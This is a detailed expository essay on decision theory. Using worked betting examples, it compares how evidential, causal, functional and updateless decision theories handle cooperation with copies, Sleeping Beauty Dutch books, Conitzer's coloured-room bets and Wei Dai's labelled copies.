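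| Link to agents who share your values | Link to the others | Your values get, if you take $1 | Your values get, if you share $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.001 | $21.00 | $30.33 |
| 0.002 | 0.0002 | $21.00 | $6.57 |
| 0.00002 | 0.00001 | $1.20 | $0.33 |

If you take the dollar, you have evidence that agents with your values do too, which is good for those values. If you share, nearly all the benefit comes from agents with other values who also share. When the link to those agents is a tenth as strong as the link to agents like you, sharing loses badly. In the last row both links are a hundred times weaker than in the first, and sharing loses because your own dollar now counts for more than all the evidence. In a much larger population your own dollar would hardly matter, and the result would depend only on the ratio of the links. With these proportions, sharing wins if the link to agents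 who share your values is at most about three times as strong as the link to the rest.

Buhler explains why the ratio might be much higher. He says that two agents are linked only if they have compatible decision theories, process information alike, and have seen compatible evidence. When two agents meet these conditions, the most likely explanation is a common origin, such as shared genes or experiences, which would also tend to give them similar values. He asks whether Alice before lunch or a superrational stranger from somewhere in the universe is more likely to match Alice after lunch in a prisoner's dilemma, and almost anyone would bet on the earlier Alice. Buhler accepts that people should in theory cooperate with the agents they are linked to. But he thinks those agents either roughly share our values already or have values we can't predict, so we would be more likely to waste our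 efforts than to gain from them. He has since said that the piece may not reflect his current views and that DiGiovanni makes the same case better.

Oesterheld responds to the worry that only close copies are linked by arguing that an agent with almost any values can follow EDT. This shows that agents with different values can reason alike, but not how often they do. Appealing to the size of the universe doesn't help either, because a universe large enough to contain countless like-minded strangers also contains countless near copies of you. So DiGiovanni and Buhler seem to have the stronger argument until someone can estimate the ratio of such strangers to near copies. Nguyen thinks the ratio is favorable enough for cooperation, but the introduction calls it "highly contested".

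None of this affects the button. You and your copy have a common origin, but each of you still wants the money for herself, so you can gain by cooperating.

### Two estimates of one link

Two people with different information can both be right to assign different values to d, as with the template record. But people can also disagree about d when they have the same information. Suppose two advisers have read your code and a near copy's, but neither can work out what the programs will output. They agree that if you pay, the near copy will pay with probability 0.9. One thinks the probability falls to 0.1 if you keep your dollar, and the other thinks it falls only to 0.7. So the first puts d at 0.8 and tells you to pay, while the second puts it at 0.2 and tells you not to.

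You pay, and so does the near copy. Both advisers gave that outcome the same probability, so it doesn't favor either of them. They disagreed about what the near copy would do if you kept your dollar, but you didn't keep it. They can't settle the disagreement by calculation either, because supposing that you keep your dollar contradicts a mathematical fact about your program.

The advisers could compare how well their methods have predicted other pairs, including pairs in which someone did keep her dollar. A better record would be a reason to trust one method over the other. But two methods might predict actual cases equally well and still disagree about cases that never happen.

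Opinions differ on whether there is a correct answer about how two agents' decisions are correlated. Oesterheld says that such correlations make sense only as degrees of belief. If you watched two similar agents repeatedly make the same choice, their choices would show no statistical correlation, because neither ever varied. He still suspects that a complete theory of reasoning would give correct values, though they would probably depend on one's starting beliefs. Buhler assumes that whether two agents are linked is an objective fact. He admits that this is controversial but thinks his conclusions would be the same without this assumption.

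Exact copies with the same inputs can't disagree about d, since they estimate it by the same method, but near copies can. If you estimate as the first adviser does and your near copy estimates as the second does, you will pay, she will keep her dollar, and you will be $1 worse off. So any list of the differences between you should include how each of you estimates the link.

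## Testing the answer with bets

Under the fourth check, your choice can still be good evidence about the choice of a copy who has seen something different, if the difference is symmetrical. But an EDT agent who accepts this will also accept some combinations of bets that are certain to lose her money.

Philosophers call such a combination a Dutch book. You would accept each bet when a bookie offers it, but together the bets guarantee a loss. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, adds the condition that you would accept them even when you know exactly how the bookie will behave. A loss you could have worked out in advance is harder to excuse than a loss to a bookie who secretly knows tomorrow's weather. He can take money from anyone, and losing to him shows only that you knew less than he did.

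### Sleeping Beauty

Most of the work on Dutch books and EDT uses the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which one person stands in for two copies. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and on Tuesday, and a drug makes her forget the first awakening. When she wakes, she can't tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

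Halfers say 1/2, because Beauty knew all along that she would wake at least once. Thirders say 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only a third of the awakenings would follow heads. The dispute continues. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) argues against one kind of halfer by asking what Beauty should believe while she is dreaming.

*Beauty and the Bets* (Hitchcock 2004) constructs a Dutch book against halfers. On Sunday, Beauty can pay $15 for a ticket that pays $30 if the coin lands tails. Each time she wakes, she can pay $10 for a ticket that pays $20 if it landed heads. If she buys every ticket, she loses $15 and wins $10 on heads, and she wins $15 and loses $10 twice on tails, so she ends up $5 poorer either way. A halfer considers each price fair, so a tiny discount would persuade her to buy each ticket.

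This works only if the halfer follows CDT. A halfer who follows EDT expects that if the coin landed tails, she will buy the second ticket on both days, so she values it at (1/2) · 10 − (1/2) · 20 = −$5 and refuses it.

Briggs found that an EDT agent who is a thirder also loses $5 whichever way the coin lands. On Sunday, she accepts a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. Each time she wakes, the bookie offers her a bet that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. She expects to win twice on tails, so she values this bet at (1/3) · (−20) + (2/3) · 10 = 0, and a tiny discount is again enough to make her accept.

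| | Halfer | Thirder |
|---|---|---|
| Follows CDT | Loses to Hitchcock's bets | Safe |
| Follows EDT | Safe | Loses to Briggs's bets |

Briggs proved that the two safe combinations are immune to every Dutch book of this sort. They both accept a repeated bet exactly when

Σ P(W) · N(W) · X(W) > 0,

where P(W) is the probability of a possible world W before any awakening, N(W) is the number of awakenings in it, and X(W) is what a single bet pays there. Tails deserves double weight because Beauty bets twice. A CDT thirder gives it double weight by raising its probability, and an EDT halfer does so by doubling the payoff. An EDT thirder does both, and a CDT halfer does neither. But the proof assumes that Beauty can't tell her awakenings apart, so that she is certain to bet the same way each time.

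### White, black and grey rooms

*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) drops that assumption. Beauty now wakes on both days, again with no memory of Monday on Tuesday, but the rooms have different colors, which are set by two fair coins. The first coin has a white side and a black side and determines the color of Monday's room. The second has a grey side and a side marked "opposite". If it lands on grey, Tuesday's room is grey. If it lands on "opposite", Tuesday's room is black when Monday's was white and white when Monday's was black.

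The bookie offers two bets:

1. Before the experiment, Beauty can pay $20 for a ticket that pays $42 if the second coin lands on grey.
2. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay $24 for a ticket that pays $33 if the second coin landed on "opposite". He offers her nothing in a grey room.

Each row below has a probability of 1/4 and shows what Beauty gains if she accepts every bet.

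| Monday | Tuesday | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Grey | +$22 | −$24 | −$2 |
| White | Black | −$20 | +$9 twice | −$2 |
| Black | White | −$20 | +$9 twice | −$2 |
| Black | Grey | +$22 | −$24 | −$2 |

Bet 1 has an expected payout of $21 and costs $20, so CDT and EDT agents both accept it. Suppose Beauty then wakes in a white room, which rules out the last row. Each of the other rows contains exactly one white awakening, so halfers and thirders should agree that each now has a probability of 1/3. The probability that the second coin landed on "opposite" is therefore 2/3.

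A CDT agent expects bet 2 to pay (2/3) · 33 = $22. It costs $24, so she refuses.

An EDT agent also considers what her choice reveals about the black room. Her reasons there would be the same with the colors swapped, so if she accepts in white, she should expect to accept in black. If the second coin landed on "opposite", she gains $9 in each room, or $18. If it landed on grey, she loses $24. The bet is worth

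(2/3) · 18 − (1/3) · 24 = $4,

and she accepts it. She would reason the same way in a black room, so she accepts every bet and loses $2 however the coins land.

Conitzer notes that this still works if she is only 99% sure that she would choose the same in both rooms. In fact, it works with much weaker links. If d is the link between her choices in the two rooms, accepting is better than refusing by

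(2/3)(9 + 9d) − (1/3) · 24 = 6d − 2.

This is twice 3d − 1, the advantage of paying at the button. So an EDT agent whose choice is linked to her copy's closely enough to make her pay the copy would also accept bet 2 if her choices in the two rooms were linked as closely.

### The loss she no longer counts

If Beauty always accepts bet 2, the four rows are worth −$24, +$18, +$18 and −$24, an average of −$3. In the white room, she drops the last row and averages the other three, which gives +$4. In the row she drops, she would have woken in a black room, accepted the bet and lost.

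According to Conitzer, the agent's observation has left her with a biased selection of black rooms. She still treats her choice as evidence about what she does in black rooms, but her calculation includes only those where accepting wins. A CDT agent avoids the bias because she ignores black rooms when she is in a white one.

He says Briggs's proof doesn't help because EDT halfers make two mistakes. They count the effects of a bet several times in worlds with several similar awakenings, and they fail to give a world extra probability for containing several awakenings they can't distinguish. In the original problem, these mistakes cancel out. But white and black awakenings are similar enough for EDT to link them and different enough for Beauty to tell them apart, so EDT halfers still make the first mistake but not the second.

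A sheet of colored paper is enough to cause this. In Michael Titelbaum's Technicolor Beauty, which Briggs discusses, a friend leaves red paper in Beauty's room on one day and blue paper on the other, in random order. The rest of the experiment is unchanged. Suppose the bookie offers Conitzer's second bet, but on tails instead of "opposite". Without the paper, an EDT halfer values it at (1/2) · 18 − (1/2) · 24 = −$3 and refuses it. With the paper, the usual halfer rule lowers her probability of heads to 1/3, whichever color she sees, so she values the bet at $4 and accepts it.

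Briggs counts this instability against the halfer rule, since the color has nothing to do with the coin. Some halfers deny that their probability should change. Conitzer's version avoids that dispute because Beauty always wakes twice, and probabilities other than 1/3 seem hard to justify there. The case is also a problem for *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), which defends halfers against Hitchcock by arguing that CDT is unsuitable for Sleeping Beauty. Adopting EDT protects a halfer only as long as her awakenings look the same.

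### Two people with one account

Memory loss isn't essential. In another version by Conitzer, two psychological twins, White and Black, replace the single Beauty. White wakes whenever the original Beauty would have woken in a white room, and Black wakes whenever she would have woken in a black one. Only White wakes with probability 1/4, only Black with probability 1/4, and both with probability 1/2. The twins can't communicate, and they bet from a joint account that both want to make as large as possible.

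If White wakes, she thinks there is a 2/3 chance that Black is awake too. If she follows EDT, she expects Black to do as she does and values bet 2 at $4, as before. Black reasons the same way. They each take half of bet 1, and their account is certain to lose $2.

Conitzer is more cautious about this version, because several rational agents can bring about a result that none of them wants, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But he points out that the prisoners want different things, whereas White and Black want the same thing. He concludes that his argument counts seriously against EDT.

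CDT copies can suffer sure losses as well. In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes two copies who each have a closed box. A coin toss decided whether both boxes contain $60 or both are empty. If you open yours, you get $60 if it is full and pay $40 if it is empty. You also pay $40 if your copy opens an empty box. Opening your box earns you $10 more on average than leaving it closed, whatever your copy does, so two CDT agents both open. If each has also bought a $65 ticket that pays $140 when the boxes are empty, each loses $5 for certain. Two EDT agents would leave the boxes closed and gain $5 each on average from the tickets.

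Schwarz doesn't think this shows that the CDT agents are irrational. Neither could have done better given the other's choice, and neither could affect that choice. That defense is less convincing for White and Black. An EDT agent in White's position accepts bet 2 only because she includes Black's likely winnings, so she can hardly treat Black's choice as irrelevant when the bets go wrong.

### Denying the link between rooms

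An EDT agent could escape by not treating her choice in a white room as evidence about choices in black rooms. With d at zero, she expects to lose $2 on bet 2, so she declines it.

Conitzer accepts that this might be reasonable for some people. If a brain examination has shown Beauty that she uses one part of her brain to decide in white rooms and a separate part to decide in black ones, her choice in one room may not be evidence about her choice in the other. But if the examination has instead shown that color doesn't influence the part that makes her decisions, it would be unreasonable for her to deny the link. The Dutch book only has to work in some case like this.

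He argues that she should expect a link even without an examination. If you see Kim being kind to someone on her left, you will expect her to be kind to other people on her left. It would be absurd not to expect the same toward people on her right, unless you had a special reason, such as knowing that she hears badly in her right ear and finds that frustrating.

An EDT agent would also withhold her dollar from almost every copy she met if even a different typeface were enough to break the link between their choices. Conitzer mentions a related restriction, under which EDT would apply to evidence about things like brain lesions and predictions but not to evidence about similar decisions, and so would ignore any evidence her choice gives about a copy's.

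Some formal work builds the restriction into EDT itself. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies a single player who forgets things, and groups the situations she can't tell apart into information sets. An EDT player in this paper assumes that if she changes her choice in one situation, she changes it throughout that information set but nowhere else. In Conitzer's case, she would refuse bet 2. But the same assumption can keep her from finding a better plan. In one of the paper's examples, a strategy worth 1 passes the test for EDT although another is worth 5/4. She could reach the better strategy only by changing her choices in two information sets together.

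### Choosing a policy first

Beauty can also keep treating her choices as linked and choose a policy before the experiment starts. If she accepts bet 2 in both white and black rooms, she expects to lose $3. If she accepts it only in white rooms, she expects to lose $1.50. If she always refuses it, she loses nothing. So she accepts bet 1, refuses bet 2, and expects to gain $1. An updateless agent, who follows the policy she would have chosen before making her observations, avoids the Dutch book while still accepting that she would act alike in both rooms.

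Under this method, she should still pay at the button. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two copies gets the lit lamp, and the lamps don't affect the payoffs. Each copy gets $2 if both pay whichever lamp they see, and nothing if both keep their dollars. However the coin lands, one copy sees the lit lamp and the other sees the unlit one. Seeing your lamp doesn't rule out any case in which your copy's choice would have cost you money, so the calculation gives the same result before and after you look. Conitzer's bets therefore give you no reason to keep your dollar. The loss comes from combining a link to the other room with an observation that removes some of its bad outcomes.

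The policy is harder to follow once Beauty is in the white room. She would have to turn down a bet worth $4 by the ordinary EDT calculation because of a loss in a world she knows is not hers. If she updates her probabilities and then applies EDT, she will abandon the policy. To stick to it, she must either bind herself in advance or decide using the probabilities she had before she woke. She can still answer 2/3 if asked how likely "opposite" is.

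### Counting the same evidence twice

Christiano describes a case in which an EDT agent bets badly even though she considers only copies who have made the same observation. You first think a mathematical statement is 50% likely to be true. Then a calculator that errs at random 1% of the time outputs "true". Someone offers you a bet in which you win $1 if the statement is true and lose $1,000 if it is false. You are now 99% sure of the statement, so if you count only your own money, the bet's expected value is 0.99 · 1 − 0.01 · 1,000 = −$9.01.

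Now suppose the universe is so large that it contains N copies of you, each with her own calculator and the same choice, and that you care equally about everyone's winnings. The copies whose calculators said "true" will do as you do. If the statement is true, there are 0.99N of them, and together they win $0.99N. If it is false, there are 0.01N, and together they lose $10N. Accepting is worth

0.99 · 0.99N − 0.01 · 10N ≈ $0.88N,

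so you accept. You would be willing to risk up to $9,801 to win $1, as if you were about 99.99% sure of the statement. Before anyone has looked at a calculator, however, the policy of accepting has an expected loss of about $4.50 per copy.

You have counted the reading twice. You first used it to raise your probability from 50% to 99%, which multiplies the odds by 99. You then used it to work out how many copies would have seen "true" in each case, which multiplies the odds by 99 again. Christiano's remedy is to leave the probability at 50% and use the reading only to count the copies. You would then risk no more than $99 to win $1, which is right for someone who is 99% sure. He concludes that, for an EDT agent, updating describes what happens within the expected-utility calculation, and that she shouldn't also update beforehand.

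Adding an earlier bet turns the case into a Dutch book against the whole group. Before the copies use their calculators, the bookie offers each of them a bet that wins $5 if the statement is false and loses $4.90 if it is true. The copies give the statement a 50% chance of being true, so they expect to gain 5 cents and accept. After the second bet, they have lost in total an average of $3.91 each if the statement is true and $5 each if it is false.

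In Briggs's terms, Christiano's agent is a thirder who follows EDT, since she raises the probability of worlds that contain more people in her position. A halfer wouldn't change her probability, because in such a large universe some copy sees "true" whether or not the statement is true, so she would follow Christiano's remedy automatically. But in Conitzer's much smaller world, the white room rules out one of the four possibilities, so even a halfer has to update.

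Changing the link also affects the two cases differently. Beauty would be safe if she considered only white rooms, because no world contains more than one of them. The calculator's users already consider only people with the same reading, and they still lose. They would do better with a wider link. If the copies who saw "false" could make the same bet on the statement being false, and the users counted those copies' winnings too, then 0.99N copies would win $1 and 0.01N would lose $1,000 whether or not the statement is true, so the users would refuse the bet.

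A thirder who follows EDT can even persuade herself that a bad lottery is a good investment. Suppose you are such a thirder and want a charity to receive as much money as possible. You could give it $10 or spend the $10 on a ticket with a 1% chance of winning it $100. You consider buying the ticket and, only if it wins, making 1,000 copies of yourself in your present state of mind. On this plan, the expected number of people in your position is 1,001 · 0.01 = 10.01 in worlds where the ticket wins and 0.99 in worlds where it loses. If you follow it, you should therefore be 91% sure of winning, which makes the ticket look worth $91, although it raises only $1 on average.

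Learning something by reasoning can cause the same problem as learning it through the senses. Take two independent statements, each 50% likely to be true. Half of your copies try to prove the first and half try to prove the second, and each succeeds if her statement is true. You prove the first, so there is a 50% chance that both are true. If they are, every copy has a proof, and if not, only half do. If you treat your choice as evidence about everyone with a proof, you will risk up to $2 to win $1 on a bet that both are true. At those stakes, the policy loses an average of 25 cents per copy. As with the white and black rooms, you have ruled out the world in which only the other half have proofs and lose their bets. An agent who knows its own program could run into this problem by finishing part of a calculation.

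### Which beliefs suit which theory

Briggs showed that two combinations are safe, but only one of them, the CDT thirder, also avoids the loss in Conitzer's colored rooms. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) proves more generally that a CDT thirder makes the choices that maximize her expected total, as judged in advance, in games where the payoffs from separate awakenings add up. Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, also favors thirding, but rejects the assumption that Beauty should maximize the expected value of her bets. He finds that under a betting strategy that is optimal in the long run, thirders, unlike halfers, are safe from Dutch books spread over time.

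In more complicated games, avoiding sure losses doesn't guarantee the best result. Tewolde and colleagues have one test for EDT with a version of halfing and another for CDT with thirding. They report that the best strategy as judged in advance always passes the EDT test, and that any strategy that passes the EDT test also passes the CDT test. But worse strategies can pass these tests too. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) finds that this can happen even when the player remembers everything, and proposes stricter tests.

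A CDT thirder still doesn't pay at the button if she is sure which of the two agents she is. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask whether a different belief about who she is could change this. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might simulate you to find out what you will do, and you might be the simulation. Taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million if you are the simulation, and costs you a thousand dollars if you aren't. A CDT agent who thinks these two possibilities are equally likely expects taking one box to be better by $499,500.

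The idea can be applied to the button. Suppose that with probability d, a simulation of you determines what your copy does, and that otherwise she chooses independently. If you are the simulation, paying gets the original you $3, which is the money you care about. If you are the original, paying costs you $1. A thirder gives a probability of d/(1 + d) to being the simulation, so she finds paying better by

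(3d − 1)/(1 + d),

which is positive when d is above 1/3. This CDT agent therefore pays in exactly the cases where an EDT agent does. A halfer would give only d/2 to being the simulation and would pay only if d were above 1/2.

Cooper and colleagues extend the method to other kinds of dependence, including some that involve no simulation. They prove that the best policy, judged in advance, is always among those a CDT agent could accept if the other agents' policies vary smoothly with hers and everyone randomizes independently. They also give a case without smoothness in which no reasonable belief about who she is would lead her to the best policy. They count a belief as reasonable if it assigns some credence to being each exact copy that might exist and none to situations that can't occur.

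Differing observations create a further difficulty. Cooper and colleagues illustrate it with twins who wear differently colored shoes. If you can see your own shoes, you know which twin you are, and under ordinary CDT you should defect. They therefore allow an agent to give some credence to situations not normally associated with what she sees. A CDT agent who sees a lit lamp would pay a copy whose lamp is dark only if she believed that she might be part of the copy's decision process.

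## Comparing the answer with functional decision theory

An EDT agent conditions on her act and on everything else she knows, so new knowledge about herself or her copy can change what she does at the button. Instead of conditioning on her act, an FDT agent supposes that her decision function has a different output and works out what else would then be different.

### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. If one displays 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other does too. Neither affects the other, and they may differ in design, but they compute the same function. When two physical systems do this, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behavior subjunctively depends on that function. (This assumes that we can say which function a physical system computes.)

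Other matches are mere coincidence or correlation. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo are both pink, choosing a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) applies the distinction to Newcomb's problem. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and that the predictor looks only at eye color. The prediction doesn't depend on the output of the agent's decision function, so an FDT agent takes both boxes whether or not she knows her eye color. An EDT agent who had never seen her own eyes would take one box, but would switch to two after looking in a mirror.

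### Supposing a different output

Let f be the decision function that you and an exact copy both run, and let x be everything each of you has observed. If f(x) were "pay", you would both pay and you would get $2, whereas if it were "keep", you would both keep your dollars and get nothing. So an FDT agent pays, as an EDT agent does when she doesn't yet know her output.

To compare the two theories in other cases, we need a counterpart to d:

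e = P(copy pays, supposing f(x) = pay) − P(copy pays, supposing f(x) = keep).

An FDT agent finds paying better by 3e − 1 dollars. The formula is the same as before, but the agent reaches it by supposing a different output of its algorithm, not by conditioning on its act. Levinstein and Soares's slogan for this is "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." Supposing a different output changes only what depends on that output, while conditioning on an act revises your beliefs about anything the act is evidence of.

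In the temperament model from the first check, r was the probability that you and your copy share the last step of reasoning. When r is 0.2, an EDT agent pays until she learns her temperament, which lowers d from 0.71 to 0.20. An FDT agent keeps her dollar throughout, because her temperament doesn't depend on what her reasoning concludes and e is therefore 0.20 both before and after she learns it. When r is 0.5, she pays whether or not she knows her temperament. Knowing her beliefs and desires can't weaken the dependence, because she never counted the part of the link that such knowledge removes.

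An FDT agent's prediction of her own choice doesn't affect how she values her options either. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an FDT agent, Fiona, who is almost certain that she will take one box in Newcomb's problem, and is therefore about 99% sure that it holds the million. She still doesn't take both boxes to get the extra thousand. To evaluate taking both, she supposes that her function outputs "both", in which case a good predictor would have predicted that. She therefore values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000.

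In the slip model from the second check, an EDT agent who is 99.9% sure that the procedure outputs "pay", and who compares bodily performances, has a d of 0.09 and keeps her dollar. An FDT agent has an e of 0.98, even if she is completely certain of the output. With that certainty, the EDT agent's d would be zero for performances and undefined for decisions. If two FDT copies somehow became certain that they would keep their dollars, they would still calculate that paying is better, so they would pay and their forecast would be wrong.

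To get this stability, an FDT agent has to suppose something impossible. If f(x) is "pay", it is "pay" as a matter of logic, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336, yet the agent has to suppose that f(x) is something else. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to asking what elliptic curves would be like if Fermat's last theorem were false. They admit that there is no satisfactory account of such reasoning, and their formula takes a map of the dependencies as given. They say that finding out how to draw that map from observation and experiment is perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

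### Same function, different inputs

So far, both copies have computed f(x). If your copy has observed y instead, she computes f(y), and running the same function no longer means that you do the same thing. Suppose one calculator adds 6288 and 1048 while another of the same model adds 6288 and 1049. If the first had displayed a different number, it wouldn't follow that the second would have too. Similarly, a function can output "pay" on x and "keep the dollar" on y.

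In the formula that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent who has observed x supposes a different value for f(x) alone. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes a case in which this goes badly. An experimenter clones a deterministic agent, then makes one clone a guard and the other an inmate at random. Each learns her own role and chooses whether to cooperate. Their payoffs are as follows:

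| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | Inmate 3, guard 4 | Inmate −5, guard 6 |
| Inmate defects | Inmate 5, guard −4 | Inmate −1, guard 0 |

The guard supposes different values for f(guard) and holds f(inmate) fixed. She finds that defecting gains her 2 if the inmate cooperates and 4 if the inmate defects. The inmate finds the same, so they both defect and average −0.5. If they had both cooperated, they would have averaged 3.5. They still both defect if one deeper computation produces both outputs, because the guard sets f(guard) directly, which cuts it off from whatever normally produces it.

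The same reasoning would stop an FDT agent from paying a copy whose instructions were in a different typeface. For her, e would be zero, whereas d for an EDT agent would still be 1. She could avoid this result by showing that f ignores the typeface, since she and her copy would then be computing the same smaller function from the same payoffs. But in some problems the copies need to act differently, and a function that ignores the difference between them will fail.

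### Wei Dai's labeled copies

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), used such a problem to expose a flaw in his first version of it. An experimenter copies you, labels one copy 1 and the other 2, and tells each copy her label. Each must then choose A or B without contacting the other. Each gets a prize, say $10, if they choose different letters, and nothing if they choose the same one.

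Suppose each copy reasons only from her own label. Copy 1 supposes first that f(1) is A and then that it is B. Neither supposition determines f(2), so if she considers both values of f(2) equally likely, each letter is worth $5 to her. Her program breaks the tie by taking the letter that comes first in the alphabet, so she chooses A. Copy 2 goes through the same steps with the labels swapped and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

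An EDT agent who chooses one act at a time does no better. Copy 1 may notice that the labels differ symmetrically, which makes her choice excellent evidence about copy 2's. She then expects to get nothing from either A or B, and breaks the tie in the same way. If the copies tossed separate coins, they would get $5 each on average.

The solution is to choose a whole policy. Each copy puts her label aside and considers the four possible rules:

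| Choice on label 1 | Choice on label 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two rules tie for best. The alphabetical tie-breaker no longer causes a problem, because both copies apply it to the same list and so both select "A on label 1, B on label 2". Each copy looks at her label and acts only after selecting the rule. The copies are once again doing one calculation on the same inputs, so whatever one selects, the other selects too.

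You could also write a program that, given label 1, is hard-coded to predict that copy 2 will choose B. It would win the prize if it had the matching prediction for label 2. But you would first have to solve the problem yourself to know which predictions to give it.

Choosing one act at a time can also fail when there is no tie. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example in which someone shows the agent the result of a coin toss and offers her $10 or $20. A simulation determines what she would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and she gets nothing if the two choices differ. Suppose she thinks the simulated agent takes the $20 with probability t. Taking the $20 is then worth 20t dollars and taking the $10 is worth 10(1 − t), so she takes the $10 if t is below 1/3. An agent who chooses a policy always takes the $20, because "$20 either way" is the best policy.

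Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that in their preferred version of FDT, agents choose policies. When a commenter on *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* pointed this out, its author accepted that choosing policies would solve the guard's problem. But policy choice isn't unique to FDT, since Wei Dai's theory uses it too. According to LessWrong, he doesn't endorse FDT's approach of intervening on a causal graph and prefers something closer to conditioning, as in EDT.

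### Which paths each theory uses

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses one kind of diagram to show how these theories differ. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each quantity and an arrow from it to each quantity it directly affects. A mechanised graph adds a second node for each quantity, its mechanism, which determines how the quantity responds to those that directly affect it. The mechanism for your choice is your decision rule, which assigns an act to each observation you might make.

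For an exact copy, the graph contains this path:

your choice ← your rule → copy's rule → copy's choice → your money.

There is also an arrow straight from your choice to your money, for the dollar you pay. Write D for your choice, R for your rule, U for your utility and O for what you have observed. The theories then calculate different things:

| Theory | Expected utility | Route from you to your copy |
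|---|---|---|
| EDT | E[U given D, O] | Back from your choice to your rule, then forward to hers |
| CDT | E[U given do(D), O] | None |
| FDT | E[U given do(R)] | Forward from your rule to hers |

Here "do" means setting a node directly, which cuts every arrow leading into it. A CDT agent sets her choice, which cuts the arrow from her rule, so she can infer nothing about her rule or the copy's and considers only the dollar she would lose. An EDT agent learns her choice, infers her rule from it, and then infers what the copy does. An FDT agent sets the rule itself.

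The arrow from your rule to your copy's rule belongs to what MacDermott and colleagues call a logical-causal graph, in which changing your rule changes what the shared code does wherever it runs. In a physical graph, changing your machine wouldn't change your copy's, and the two rules would instead have a common cause, the source code. An EDT agent pays on either graph because, even without the arrow, her rule is evidence about the source code and therefore about her copy's rule. An agent who chose the best rule on the physical graph would keep her dollar, since her rule wouldn't affect her copy's.

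The graph also shows that learning the value of a quantity in the middle of the EDT agent's path blocks the path at that point. Seeing the copy's choice blocks it at one end, and knowing what her rule outputs blocks it at the other. Knowing her beliefs and desires blocks only the routes that pass through them. If she knows the code but hasn't worked out what it does, the path stays open, as in the third check, so a graph for real agents can't treat knowing the code as knowing its output. An FDT agent starts from the rule and doesn't condition on her observations, so none of this knowledge blocks her path.

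An observation can also open a path between two variables. In the blackmail case, the message opens one between the agent's payment and the scandal. An FDT agent doesn't condition on the message, and refuses to pay.

MacDermott and colleagues treat FDT as a combination of two features, logical causation and updatelessness. To separate them, they use a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The predictor has put in the million only if she predicted that you would leave the thousand behind if you saw the million. An EDT agent who sees a full box takes both boxes, since she can't learn anything more about its contents. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, such EDT agents average about $11,000, while agents who would take only the full box average $990,010.

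Updateless versions of EDT and CDT both take one box here. But updateless CDT still defects against an exact copy, whereas ordinary EDT cooperates. So cooperating with an exact copy requires considering either the evidence your choice gives about the copy's choice or the logical link between the two, and leaving the visible thousand requires updatelessness. MacDermott and colleagues think that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two seem to differ only in problems that philosophers regard as questionable, such as the smoking lesion. Updateless EDT also needs no theory of logical causes.

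They add that choosing a rule isn't enough if you still condition on what you have seen. In the typeface example, once you know that your instructions are in Times New Roman, the best rule for you is "keep in Times New Roman, pay in Arial", which gets you $3. Your copy prefers the opposite rule for the same reason, so you both keep your dollars. This is the exception Dennis makes for himself in the fourth check. If you evaluate the rules without using your own typeface, "pay in both" averages $2 and either one-sided rule averages $1.

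### Five cases compared

In the table below, a coin toss decides who gets which room wherever the rooms differ. In the last row, the toss decides who chooses first. The third column is for agents who follow the published formula, and the fourth is for agents who choose a policy before the toss.

| Case | EDT | FDT, choosing an act | FDT, choosing a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output unknown, same input | Pays | Pays | Pays |
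| Output predicted, 99.9% sure of "pay" | Pays if she compares decisions, keeps if she compares performances with independent slips | Pays | Pays |
| Irrelevant difference, such as the typeface | Pays | Keeps | Pays |
| Relevant difference: paying costs you $1 and your copy $4 | Keeps | Keeps | Pays |
| Copy's choice already known: you see that she has paid | Keeps | Keeps, unless she paid because she predicted that you would | Pays |

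The fourth row may be surprising, because a policy-choosing agent in the cheap room pays $1 even though her copy won't pay $4 to send her $3. She pays because she chooses the policy that does best on average given that, before the toss, she could have ended up in either room. The rule "pay if it costs $1, keep if it costs $4" gives one copy $3 and costs the other $1, an average gain of $1. Paying in both rooms averages $0.50, and never paying averages nothing. An updateless EDT agent also pays in the cheap room, so the reason is updatelessness rather than any dependence between the two choices. Someone who had always known that she would be in the cheap room would keep her dollar.

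The last row drops the earlier assumption that neither agent sees what the other has done. If the first agent to choose pays, and the second sees this and pays too, both get $2. If the second keeps her dollar instead, she gets $3 and the first loses $1, so that policy averages $1. An EDT agent who has seen her copy pay gets no further evidence about the copy's choice from her own, so she keeps her dollar.

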